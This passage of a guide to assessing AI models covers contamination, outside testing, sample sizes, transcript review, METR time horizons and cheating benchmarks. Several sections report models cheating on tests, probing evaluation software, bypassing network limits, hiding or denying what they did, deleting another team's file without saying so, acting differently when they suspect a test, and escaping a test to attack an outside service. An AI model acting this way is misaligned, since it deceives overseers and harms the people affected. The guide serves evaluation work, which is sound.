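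The GSM8K result also shows that overlap doesn't always inflate scores. Frontier models do as well on new versions of those problems as on the originals, so a model may recite a GSM8K problem that it could have solved anyway. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, measured the effect of exposure directly. He created 2,048 programming tasks whose answers depended on a private fact that no model could work out, and trained two copies of each model, each on the facts for a different half of the tasks. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.22 to 10.66 percentage points, depending on the model and type of task, and still helped when he reworded the tasks. Those figures can't be used to correct scores on other tests, because each fact appeared in training many times and a model without it could only guess. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise advises looking for a gap measured on the model in question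 rather than borrowing one from another model's audit.

### A worked example

Suppose that a model answers 80% of 200 public questions correctly and 68% of 200 new, matched ones. The gap is 12 points. Treating the two sets as independent samples, its standard error is:

√(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 200 + 0.68 × 0.32 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.043, or about 4.3 points

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 8.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 3.5 to 20.5 points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, but the true gap could be small or very large.

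The new questions might also be harder. The assessor can check this by giving both sets to a model whose training ended before the public questions appeared. If that model scores 60% on the public questions and 56% on the new ones, about 4 of the 12 points probably reflect difficulty, leaving 8 that may reflect familiarity. But the comparison now combines the uncertainty of four scores, and the interval for those 8 points runs from about −5 to 21. With 800 questions in each set, it would run from about 1.5 to 14.5. An assessor who plans to use a control model therefore needs many more questions than the simple comparison requires.

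### Public against private questions

Some tests already have a private part, which saves writing new questions. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, has 30 public questions and 112 private ones. The 28 models tested scored 68.3% on the public questions and 72.0% on the private ones, whereas memorisation would raise the public score. The researchers conclude only that the public questions are not easier for the models, and don't treat the comparison as a test for overlap. The comparison could still serve as a baseline, because it would be suspicious if later models did better on the public questions.

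METR ran such a comparison in March 2026 on the tasks behind its time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. About 15% of the tasks are public: 1 of 66 very short ones, 28 of 157 in a broader set called HCAST, and all five in RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. For most models, leaving out the public tasks changed the horizon by no more than 5 to 10%, in either direction. For Claude Opus 4.6, it cut the estimate by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

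Almost all of that drop came from RE-Bench. On four of its tasks, the earlier Opus 4.5 succeeded in between 0% and 50% of attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's own simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. RE-Bench tasks ask for code that runs faster or performs better, and Opus 4.6 is generally strong at this kind of optimisation. METR therefore suspects that the estimate dropped because it is sensitive to a handful of tasks, not because the model had seen the answers.

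This explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it. Every RE-Bench task is public, so leaving out the public tasks also removes a whole type of work that the model is especially good at. Outsiders also can't check Anthropic's answer without its training data. Testing the model on private optimisation tasks of similar length would distinguish the two explanations. Until someone does that, it is fairest to quote both horizons along with METR's explanation. Both horizons fall within METR's margin of error, which often extends to half or double the estimate.

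### What raw results add

METR could make this comparison because it had the result of every attempt at every task. When an evaluator publishes such data, outsiders can do similar work. Gus Hamilton, for example, fitted a different type of curve to METR's time-horizon data, and METR later included that curve among the alternatives it tried.

Few developers publish results in this form. A community repository called Every Eval Ever collects them in a common format, sometimes including results for individual questions, and Reuel and colleagues used it in their audit of published scores. When a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, the outside parties had filled in 16.6% of the fields needed to reproduce it, and the developers had filled in none.

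Outsiders can't use raw results to find tests that the developer chose not to publish. IBM is unusually frank in disclosing that it gives two leaderboard operators early access to its models, sees its scores privately and can then keep them off the public leaderboard. Its disclosure is a reason to ask any developer how many tests it ran as well as how it scored.

### Publishing a test without spoiling it

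Outsiders can check a test's questions for errors only if they can read them, but published questions could end up in the next model's training data. Agents with web access can also look up the answers during the test, as *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) notes, so keeping the questions out of training data isn't always enough.

A common compromise is to publish a sample of the questions and keep the rest private, as AusClinBench does. Readers can then judge the style of the questions but must trust the test's owners about the unpublished ones. The owners can publish a hash, a digital fingerprint of the private file, to prove later that they haven't changed the questions. In public files, they can include a canary string, a unique run of characters that developers can use to filter the file out of their training data. A model that can reproduce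 the string was probably trained on the file. Canaries depend on developers' cooperation, and they fail when someone copies the questions without the string.

Other test-makers regularly replace their questions. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench draw new ones from recent material, and Cheng and colleagues write programs that can then generate new versions of a problem almost for free. Creating the programs for all 1,319 GSM8K problems cost about $100. Experts accepted all 220 of the competition-level items they checked, but initially accepted only 75.4% of problems that were made harder as well as new. Repairs raised that share to 95.1%.

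This works only where a program can compute the answer. Many tests of dangerous biological knowledge depend on expert judgement, so replacing their questions means paying experts again. Publishing the old questions could also spread hazardous information. For those tests, outsiders may have to rely on an independent reviewer who has read the private questions.

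## How to test a released model from outside

An assessor who doubts a developer's result, or who cares about a risk the developer never tested, can run a new test on the released model. For example, a ministry might want an AI agent to tidy its shared drives but worry that the agent will delete other teams' files. No model card is likely to cover exactly that risk, but two or three people can test for it.

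### From a worry to a set of tasks

The team should first write down the claim it wants to test. The claim should be specific enough for a test to refute, such as "The agent wrongly deletes files in fewer than 1% of clean-up jobs" rather than "The agent is safe." Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* gives policymakers a framework for working out which claims about a model the evidence supports.

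A team can save work by checking whether someone has already measured the same thing. Concordia AI tracks models from 15 developers in four risk areas, including cyberattacks and loss of control (*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*). The research organisation FAR.AI ranks models by the strength of their safeguards (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*). A team can often reuse part of an existing test and spend its time on the missing tasks.

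Testers should define failure for each task before the first run. In the ministry's test, the agent fails if it deletes another team's file or starts to delete it but is stopped by an error, though testers should count the two separately. The test also needs harmless jobs, because otherwise an agent that refuses to delete anything would get a perfect score. For this reason, Scale AI's *Fortress*, a test of safeguards with more than 1,010 adversarial prompts, pairs every harmful prompt with a harmless one and scores dangerous answers and needless refusals separately.

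Someone should also try every task by hand to make sure it can be solved. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) once set up an unsolvable cybersecurity task by mistake. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), the model kept trying, ran code on an outside service and used it to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt did no damage because the institute had secured those systems well. A small team should give an agent only fake files and accounts, and block its access to everything else.

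### Fixing the version and the settings

A product name such as "ChatGPT" does not identify a specific model. The company can change the model, its hidden instructions or its filters without changing the name, as OpenAI did with the 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. Some developers offer dated versions to programmers, and a team should use one of those if it can, though the filters around the model may still change.

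The team should record the exact version, the dates of the test, the instructions, the tools, the reasoning setting and the limits on time and tokens. It can also run the same 20 or so tasks at the beginning, middle and end of the test. A large change in those scores suggests that the product has changed and the team shouldn't combine the early and late results. Small changes will go unnoticed with so few tasks, so finishing the whole test within a few days is better protection.

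### Elicitation and refusals

The settings for a test of tendency, like the ministry's, should match the planned use. A capability test needs stronger elicitation. The team should find the best instructions, tools and time limits on practice tasks, then keep them fixed for the real tasks, since adjusting them there would inflate the score.

Unequal effort also makes comparisons between models unfair. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, the two companies tested each other's released models in 2025, and Anthropic acknowledged that its set-up might have disadvantaged OpenAI's models, especially on tasks involving outside tools. If a company with that much expertise can't be sure it brought out a rival model's full abilities, a small team should treat a low score as a lower limit on what the model can do.

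Refusals can hide an ability completely. In the same exercise, Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of how often models make up facts. A model that refuses 70 of 100 questions and gets 24 of the other 30 right scores 24% if refusals count as wrong and 80% if they are excluded. Neither figure measures what the model knows, because it may have refused the hardest questions or the most sensitive ones. The team should report the number of right answers, wrong answers and refusals.

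A refusal shows that a model has a safeguard, but not whether it has the knowledge to answer. An outsider who can't get past refusals lawfully and safely should therefore test related harmless skills. For example, if a model is good at ordinary laboratory troubleshooting, that suggests it has much of the knowledge that a refusal on a dangerous topic would hide.

### How many runs are enough?

Models can give different answers to the same prompt, so a single run shows little about how often something happens. Suppose the ministry's agent completes 100 jobs without a wrongful deletion. Its true failure rate could still be about 3%, because an agent with that rate would get through 100 jobs cleanly about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). By the usual 95% standard, 3% is therefore roughly the highest rate that the result leaves open. For any test with no failures, a good approximation is:

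highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of runs

The ministry would need about 300 runs without a wrongful deletion to support its claim of "fewer than 1%". With only 100 such runs, the upper limit on the rate would be about 3%, or 300 wrongful deletions a month if the ministry expects 10,000 jobs a month.

Comparing two models takes more runs than people expect. If their true failure rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of runs needed for each model is about:

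*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The constant 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For rates of 0.8% and 4.1%, which come up again below, *n* is about 340. Even with that many, the team would expect only about 3 failures from the better model and 14 from the worse.

These formulas assume independent runs, but repeats of the same task are not independent. If a model always fails one task and always passes the others, running each task five times adds no information. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of repeats per task and *r* is how strongly the repeats resemble each other, from 0 to 1. With 25 tasks, five repeats and an *r* of 0.5, 125 runs give only about as much information as 42 independent ones. Even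 if none of them fails, the failure rate could still be about 7%. A team that can do more runs should usually write new tasks instead of repeating the old ones.

### Reading the transcripts

A transcript records what the model wrote and did during a run. Someone has to read transcripts because, as the AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains, a model may seem to have solved a hard task when it has really exploited the task or its surroundings.

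Britain's safety institute ran five leading models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 runs (14.1%) and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The true rates could be higher because reviewers may have missed some cases. The more capable models didn't cheat more. Models looked up answers online, worked around network restrictions and probed the evaluation software.

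Asking a model what it did is a poor check for cheating. In less than half of cases, the models named what they had done and said it was wrong. Reading their written reasoning helped only partly, because some models wrote very little about the step in question. The institute therefore combines manual review with another language model that flags suspicious runs. The US standards agency NIST used a similar approach on its past tests. People confirmed each successful case of cheating that its software found, but the agency warns that the software could have missed others. A small team can copy this by reading every flagged run, every surprising success and a random sample of the rest. The sample shows roughly how much the software misses.

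Cheating also affects how to score a capability test. If a model solves 40 of 100 tasks but cheats on 8 of those 40, its score without cheating would be between 32% and 40%, because it might have solved some of the 8 properly. Both ends of the range are worth reporting.

Whether a test counts attempts or people can matter just as much. In November 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan held a public contest in which people tried to get models to misbehave. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, but 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, or 26%, succeeded at least once. The 2.8% is the success rate for a single message, so it would mislead a ministry worried about persistent attackers, who are better described by the 26%.

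### A public product or downloaded weights

| | Public product | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| What the team tests | The model with the company's filters and hidden instructions | The model alone, or with safeguards the team adds |
| Repeating the test later | Only if the company keeps the same version available | Possible for as long as someone keeps the files |
| Internal workings | Hidden | Open to study |
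| Main cost | A fee for each use | Renting or buying powerful computers |
| Permission | The company's terms, and it can close the account | The licence, with no account to close |
| Who the result applies to | Users of that product at that time | Users who run the model unchanged |

Testing a public product is usually the better way to learn what its customers will experience. An open-weight model can be tested more thoroughly and repeatably, but the results apply less widely because users can alter the model and the developer can't recall the copies. A report on an open-weight model should therefore describe how it behaved as released and, separately, what it might do after changes. A low rate of harmful answers from the original version is little evidence of how an altered version will behave. A high capability score is more likely to hold after changes, because someone who modifies a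 model can normally keep its skills.

In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, compared three open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks (*CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). On software engineering and cybersecurity, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The largest differences were in security. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted by an attacker. In simulations, some sent phishing emails and ran malware.

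The difference between 94% and 8% is far too large to be due to chance, but it applies to one technique and to models that have since been replaced. It also reflects only the models' own resistance, and a business running R1-0528 could add filters. CAISI, which ran the test, was not neutral, because it belongs to the US Commerce Department, which presented the results as proof that American AI was ahead. Other researchers can still check the DeepSeek results by downloading the same models, which they couldn't do with a hosted model that the company had withdrawn.

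### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan launched its public tracker on 1 December 2026 with 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, which means getting a good score or finishing a task through a shortcut that defeats its purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments. Each variant was run five times, so every model had at least 125 runs. In one scenario, a user asked an agent to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and reported nothing.

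| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, averaged over the 25 scenarios. Some news outlets wrongly reported this as the share of scenarios in which it cheated. The model may have cheated at least once in nearly all of them.

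The gap between the top and bottom of the table is real, but the order near the top is uncertain. In a test of 125 runs, 0.8% is a single cheating run, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4.4%. Gray Swan's interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. A buyer could reasonably prefer any of the top few models to Grok 4.7 based on these results, but they don't justify choosing Astra over Fable.

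The rates also don't measure how often the models cheat in ordinary use. The scenarios resemble ordinary tasks, but Gray Swan chose them to see whether agents would cheat, and most office work may offer no tempting shortcut. Suppose one real task in 50 offers one, and a model never cheats on the others. A model with a 4.1% rate would then cheat on about 8 of 10,000 tasks, and one with a 62.8% rate on about 126. The models might still rank in the same order in ordinary use.

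A second test partly supports Gray Swan's ranking but found different rates, so the exact figures call for caution. In October 2026 the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published CheatBench, on which Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate, 11%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. That is almost three times its rate in Gray Swan's test. Grok scored 78%, and Gemini and DeepSeek 75% each. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had the second-lowest rate, 39%, so any OpenAI model on the list cheated at least that often, whereas OpenAI's models led Gray Swan's table. OpenAI's models may have improved between the two tests, since Astra came out in November, or the tests may elicit cheating in different ways. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's creators, told IT Brew that plain instructions such as "Do your own work" sometimes reduce cheating, so a buyer should repeat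 a few such scenarios with its own instructions.

Gray Swan does business with many of the companies it ranks. *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026), a funding announcement, names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its platform and counts 11 system cards that cite its work. Madrona, one of its investors, adds Amazon and Google DeepMind in *Defining The Frontier of AI Security*. Gray Swan advertises evaluations that developers can cite in their model cards, and it built 12 benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it also ranks. In 2024, its co-founder Zico Kolter joined the board of OpenAI, the company that came first in the ranking, and he has chaired the board's safety committee. CheatBench isn't entirely separate from Gray Swan, because Dan Hendrycks, who leads the Center for AI Safety, used to be involved in the company (Leicht, *The AI Eval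 Political Economy*).

Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself and follows a written policy on conflicts of interest. The results don't consistently favour its partners. A Google model ranked worst for cheating, and an Nvidia model was worst at resisting instructions hidden in the material it was reading, following them within 15 attempts in 94.3% of cases. Google's newest models did best on that test. Gray Swan publishes its data for each model and environment, so outsiders can recalculate the averages, but they can't judge whether the scenarios are fair because the test items are private.

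### When the model suspects a test

A clean result is less informative if the model behaved well because it suspected a test, and such evaluation awareness has become common. The UK's AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the wider trend. OpenAI has also reported that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

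Anthropic used a stricter measure, based on signs inside the model that awareness of a test shaped a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts met this standard, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The post's main criticism is that Anthropic barely estimated the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than usual, but it might also take risks because it thinks the files and people are fictional.

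The two percentages lead to very different conclusions. Suppose a model completes 300 runs without a failure, and only the runs unaffected by awareness of being tested count as evidence about real use. If awareness affected 43% of the runs, 171 are left, and the true failure rate could be up to about 1.7% instead of 1%. If it affected 96%, only 12 are left, and the rate could be as high as 22%. The second calculation is probably too pessimistic, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and still act as it would otherwise, but an assessor who doesn't know the effect of awareness can't rule it out.

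Outsiders can make tests harder to detect by making them realistic. Inconsistent data or tools that respond oddly can reveal a test, so the ministry could copy the structure and naming conventions of a real drive when it builds its fake one. The team can also compare runs in which the model's output mentioned a test with runs in which it didn't. This comparison provides only weak evidence, because a model may detect signs of a test without mentioning them, and the most artificial-looking scenarios may differ in other ways too. With an open-weight model, researchers can look for signs of test awareness inside the model, as Anthropic did with its own. Even if the model detected the test, a failure shows that it misbehaves under at least some conditions.

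### What a small team can afford

Reading the transcripts usually costs more than running the model. Suppose each of 340 agent runs uses 2 million tokens at $5 per million. Running one model would cost $3,400. Spending ten minutes on each transcript would take about 57 hours, so two people could test three models in roughly a month, including time to write the tasks. A test with short questions might cost less than $100 to run. These prices are invented, and long tasks or heavy reasoning can multiply the cost.

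Most small teams can't run uplift studies with human volunteers, laboratory experiments or realistic copies of large computer networks. They also can't provide the security needed to run a very capable agent on hacking tasks. Faisal recounts that when OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. A team that can't contain such an agent should use other people's results or choose a less dangerous task.

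### Terms of service and safe harbour

Testing a model's safeguards can look like misuse, and a developer's usage policy may forbid it. The company can then close the tester's account, which may also cut off other work at the tester's university or newspaper. A ban mid-test also distorts the results, because the missing runs are likely to be the most sensitive ones. The team should report how many runs it lost and at what point in the test.

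Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation, and that developers' policies often discouraged it. The brief proposes legal and technical safe harbours for good-faith research. The legal one would protect researchers from being sued if they followed agreed rules, and the technical one would stop companies from closing their accounts. Without such protection, a company can in effect decide who examines its models, and its terms are more likely to deter careful researchers than criminals.

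Developers struggle to tell researchers from attackers because a request for help with a weapon looks the same from either. If developers promised not to act against "researchers", attackers could claim to be researchers. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, accepts that outside assessments can confirm safety claims and add independence and expertise, but wants them to be secure and suited to their purpose "where appropriate", which leaves much of the choice with the developer. If an independent body approved researchers in advance, that would meet the concern about attackers without letting companies pick their own critics, though someone would have to pay for the vetting and journalists might object to registering.

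Until such a scheme exists, a team should read the developer's current terms, ask for written permission when a test comes close to a forbidden use, and run that test from a separate account. The ministry's test of deleted files should not need permission, because the ministry asks the agent only to do ordinary work.

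## How to measure and project capability trends

A test measures one model at one moment. If a ministry spends two months testing an agent, the developer may release a better one before the ministry finishes its report. Unlike a single test, a trend can show whether a new model is out of line with earlier ones, which is a reason to examine it more closely. Trends also give a rough idea of how soon models may reach a level that worries the assessor, such as completing a month-long hacking project unaided.

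Ordinary benchmark scores are awkward for tracking capability trends because they stop at 100%. Once most models score 95%, further progress hardly shows. METR's time horizon partly avoids this problem because it measures ability in hours of human work instead of as a percentage.

### From human times to a trend line

METR first measures how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to finish the tasks as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to a very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no usable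 times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

Next, METR runs the AI agent on the same tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff use a small set of practice tasks to choose the agent's tools and settings, then run the agent six times on each main task. Software and human reviewers check for cheating, and each run counts as a pass or a fail.

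METR then fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the passes and fails. For a task that takes a person time *t*, the curve gives the model's chance of success as:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*β* × (ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *h* is the model's time horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance is exactly one half. METR picks the *h* and *β* that make the observed results most likely, and gives each task less weight if it belongs to a large family of similar ones. The horizon for any other success rate *p* follows from the same curve:

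horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

If a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an invented slope of 0.6, the curve predicts that it will succeed on about 82% of one-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 1.2 hours. Someone could truthfully say that this model handles 12-hour tasks, at 50% success, or 70-minute tasks, at 80%, so a horizon is hard to interpret without its success rate.

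The success rate that matters depends on the risk. An office that lets an agent work unsupervised needs a high success rate. A criminal who can immediately see whether an attack has worked, and try again if it hasn't, may be satisfied with 50% or much less.

The last step is to plot each leading model's horizon against its release date, on a scale where every doubling takes up the same height, and draw a straight line through the points. The slope gives the doubling time. For example, in METR's January 2026 figures, GPT-4 (March 2023) had a horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 (August 2025) had one of 214 minutes. That is a 61-fold increase, or 5.9 doublings in 29 months, or one doubling about every 149 days. METR's line through all the leading models since 2023 gives a doubling time of 131 days.

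The horizon measures task length by the time people need, though it is often misread as the time an agent can work on its own. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent has a 50% chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

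### How the estimates have moved

If the horizon doubles every *d* days, it grows by a factor of 2^(365/*d*) each year, so small changes in *d* greatly affect projections.

| Published | Period or models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
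| November 2026 | Frontier models up to GPT-6 Astra | About 3.6 months | 10 times |

A capability trend can seem to speed up because the evaluator has changed the tasks. In January, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 and corrected or removed some old tasks. Although most of the models stayed the same, the estimated doubling time for time horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. On the revised set, GPT-4's horizon fell by as much as 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%.

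By spring the best models were passing some of METR's hardest tasks. METR needs plenty of tasks that a model fails to estimate its time horizon, the task length at which its success rate drops to half. Lee (2026) reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 failed so few tasks that the 95% interval for its 12-hour horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. The human data were also weakest for the long tasks. In January METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest.

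In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks that models could complete was doubling about every 3.6 months.

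The new estimate of about 110 days per doubling is shorter than METR's January estimate of 131 days, but it falls within that estimate's 95% interval of 107 to 161 days. The two figures therefore don't establish that progress sped up during 2026. Faisal also writes that METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months, but METR's March 2025 figure was about seven. The new estimate, 3.6 months, would look almost unchanged from four months but nearly twice as fast as seven. The fairest comparison is with METR's other estimate for recent models, 131 days, or 4.3 months.

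The same intervals help an assessor judge whether a single model departs from the trend. Opus 4.6's horizon was about 12 hours, roughly twice that of GPT-5.2, which was released two months earlier. At 131 days per doubling, two months should add only about 40%, which would have put Opus 4.6 at a little over 8 hours. Since 8 hours is well inside the interval of 5 to 66, an assessor could have treated the result as a reason for more tests, but not as proof of a jump above the trend.

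### How much depends on the analysis

The logistic curve has only two adjustable numbers, which can produce odd results. In its March 2026 review, METR altered Opus 4.6's data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The model's few failures on very easy tasks had made the curve shallower, which kept the predicted success rate higher on long tasks. Removing those failures made the curve steeper and almost doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours.

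METR tried about a dozen other curves and fitting methods. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR had also just corrected a mistake in its method that had inflated some recent horizons by as much as a quarter.

The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the expert estimates within a factor of four. Some tasks probably rank among the longest because someone overestimated their length. One rough correction for this would cut the strongest models' horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out any cut between zero and 60%.

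Most of these corrections lower the estimates, which gives an assessor reason to suspect that the published 50% horizons of early 2026 were somewhat too high. METR replies that nearly all the corrected results stay within its published intervals, which mainly reflect which tasks are in the collection. METR considers the selection of tasks a bigger source of error than any choice of curve.

The doubling time is much less sensitive to errors in the human times than the horizons are. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with uncertain human times. An error as large as the typical difference between testers moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no variation changed the doubling time by more than 10%. This is because making every horizon twice as long as it should be moves the whole line up without changing its slope.

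Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the slope. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best testers, whose fast times would make those tasks look shorter than they are for an average professional. METR would then underestimate recent models' horizons and how fast horizons are growing. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and has asked METR for the data.

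### Are longer tasks always harder?

METR's curve assumes that tasks get harder for AI at a steady rate as they take people longer. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, dropped that assumption. They estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 models on 228 tasks, then fitted a flexible curve to show how difficulty rises with the time people take.

The ability required hardly rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. A model that can do three-minute tasks needs little extra ability to do half-hour ones, but going from half an hour to five hours is a real advance. Both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The alternative method also predicted results on tasks it had not seen somewhat better than METR's did, mostly for older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

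Today's leading models are long past that flat stretch, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially. When they plotted each model's estimated ability instead of its horizon and rescaled the result, they got almost the same chart as METR. So METR seems to be tracking something real, even if a given number of hours doesn't always represent the same amount of ability.

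Their finding matters more for projecting future progress. Nobody knows whether difficulty increases as much from a 40-hour task to a 400-hour one as it does from a four-hour task to a 40-hour one. If difficulty again rises only slightly as tasks get longer, a small gain in ability could greatly extend the horizon, but if it rises steeply, the horizon could stall while models keep improving.

How long a task takes people is also a poor guide to how difficult it is for models in some kinds of work. METR found only a weak link between the two for questions about videos, and other researchers found the same for a broad range of economically useful tasks. An assessor who wants a time horizon for a skill such as laboratory planning should first check that models fail more often on the tasks that take people longer.

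### Tidy tests and real work

METR's software tasks have clear instructions and are scored by a program. Few penalize mistakes, and none involve working with other people. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that we can learn almost nothing from the graph about whether AI will replace or threaten workers, because the tasks are contrived and the human testers were few and unrepresentative.

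OpenAI and Google have now published success rates for agents on their own staff's work, which give an idea of the gap between benchmark projections and performance on real work. From these rates, *The Real World vs the Graphs* (Naam, 2026) calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and about 9 minutes at Google. Horizons projected from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Some difference is expected, because METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who knows it well might work up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold difference in speed would leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

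A gap of 33 times is only about five doublings. If agents improved as fast on real work as on the benchmark, their performance on real work would lag by about 18 months. Naam's more important claim is therefore that agents are improving more slowly on real work, so the gap is widening.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows a rough check of METR's doubling time. Between March and October, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting the type of curve METR uses to each month's two figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October. The horizon therefore doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months.

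Extending the same two curves to 80% success gives task lengths of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, almost no growth. On this reading, Naam is right about reliability and METR is right about reach, since OpenAI's agents learned to finish many more long tasks but still failed a good share of short ones. The calculation extrapolates well beyond the four numbers it rests on, and OpenAI's researchers may have given the agents harder work as the models improved. Still, it suggests that neither the 50% figure nor the 80% figure is enough on its own to describe how the agents changed.

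The type of work also made a large difference. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those involving writing code for the systems that serve its models.

METR has never claimed that its tasks resemble a normal job, and it found early on that agents do worse on messier tasks. In November it added tasks that depend on judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff rated none of them as clearly useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers can train models intensively on problems that a computer can mark, so it makes sense that coding and mathematics are ahead.

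The tidiness of METR's tasks is sometimes a smaller problem for risk assessors than for economists. Breaking into a computer resembles these tasks, which software scores, because an attempt either works or fails and the attacker finds out quickly. METR's time horizon is therefore probably a better guide to the risk of hacking than to the risk of fraud that depends on winning someone's trust over weeks, or to the risk of a model helping to plan a biological attack.

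### The Epoch Capabilities Index

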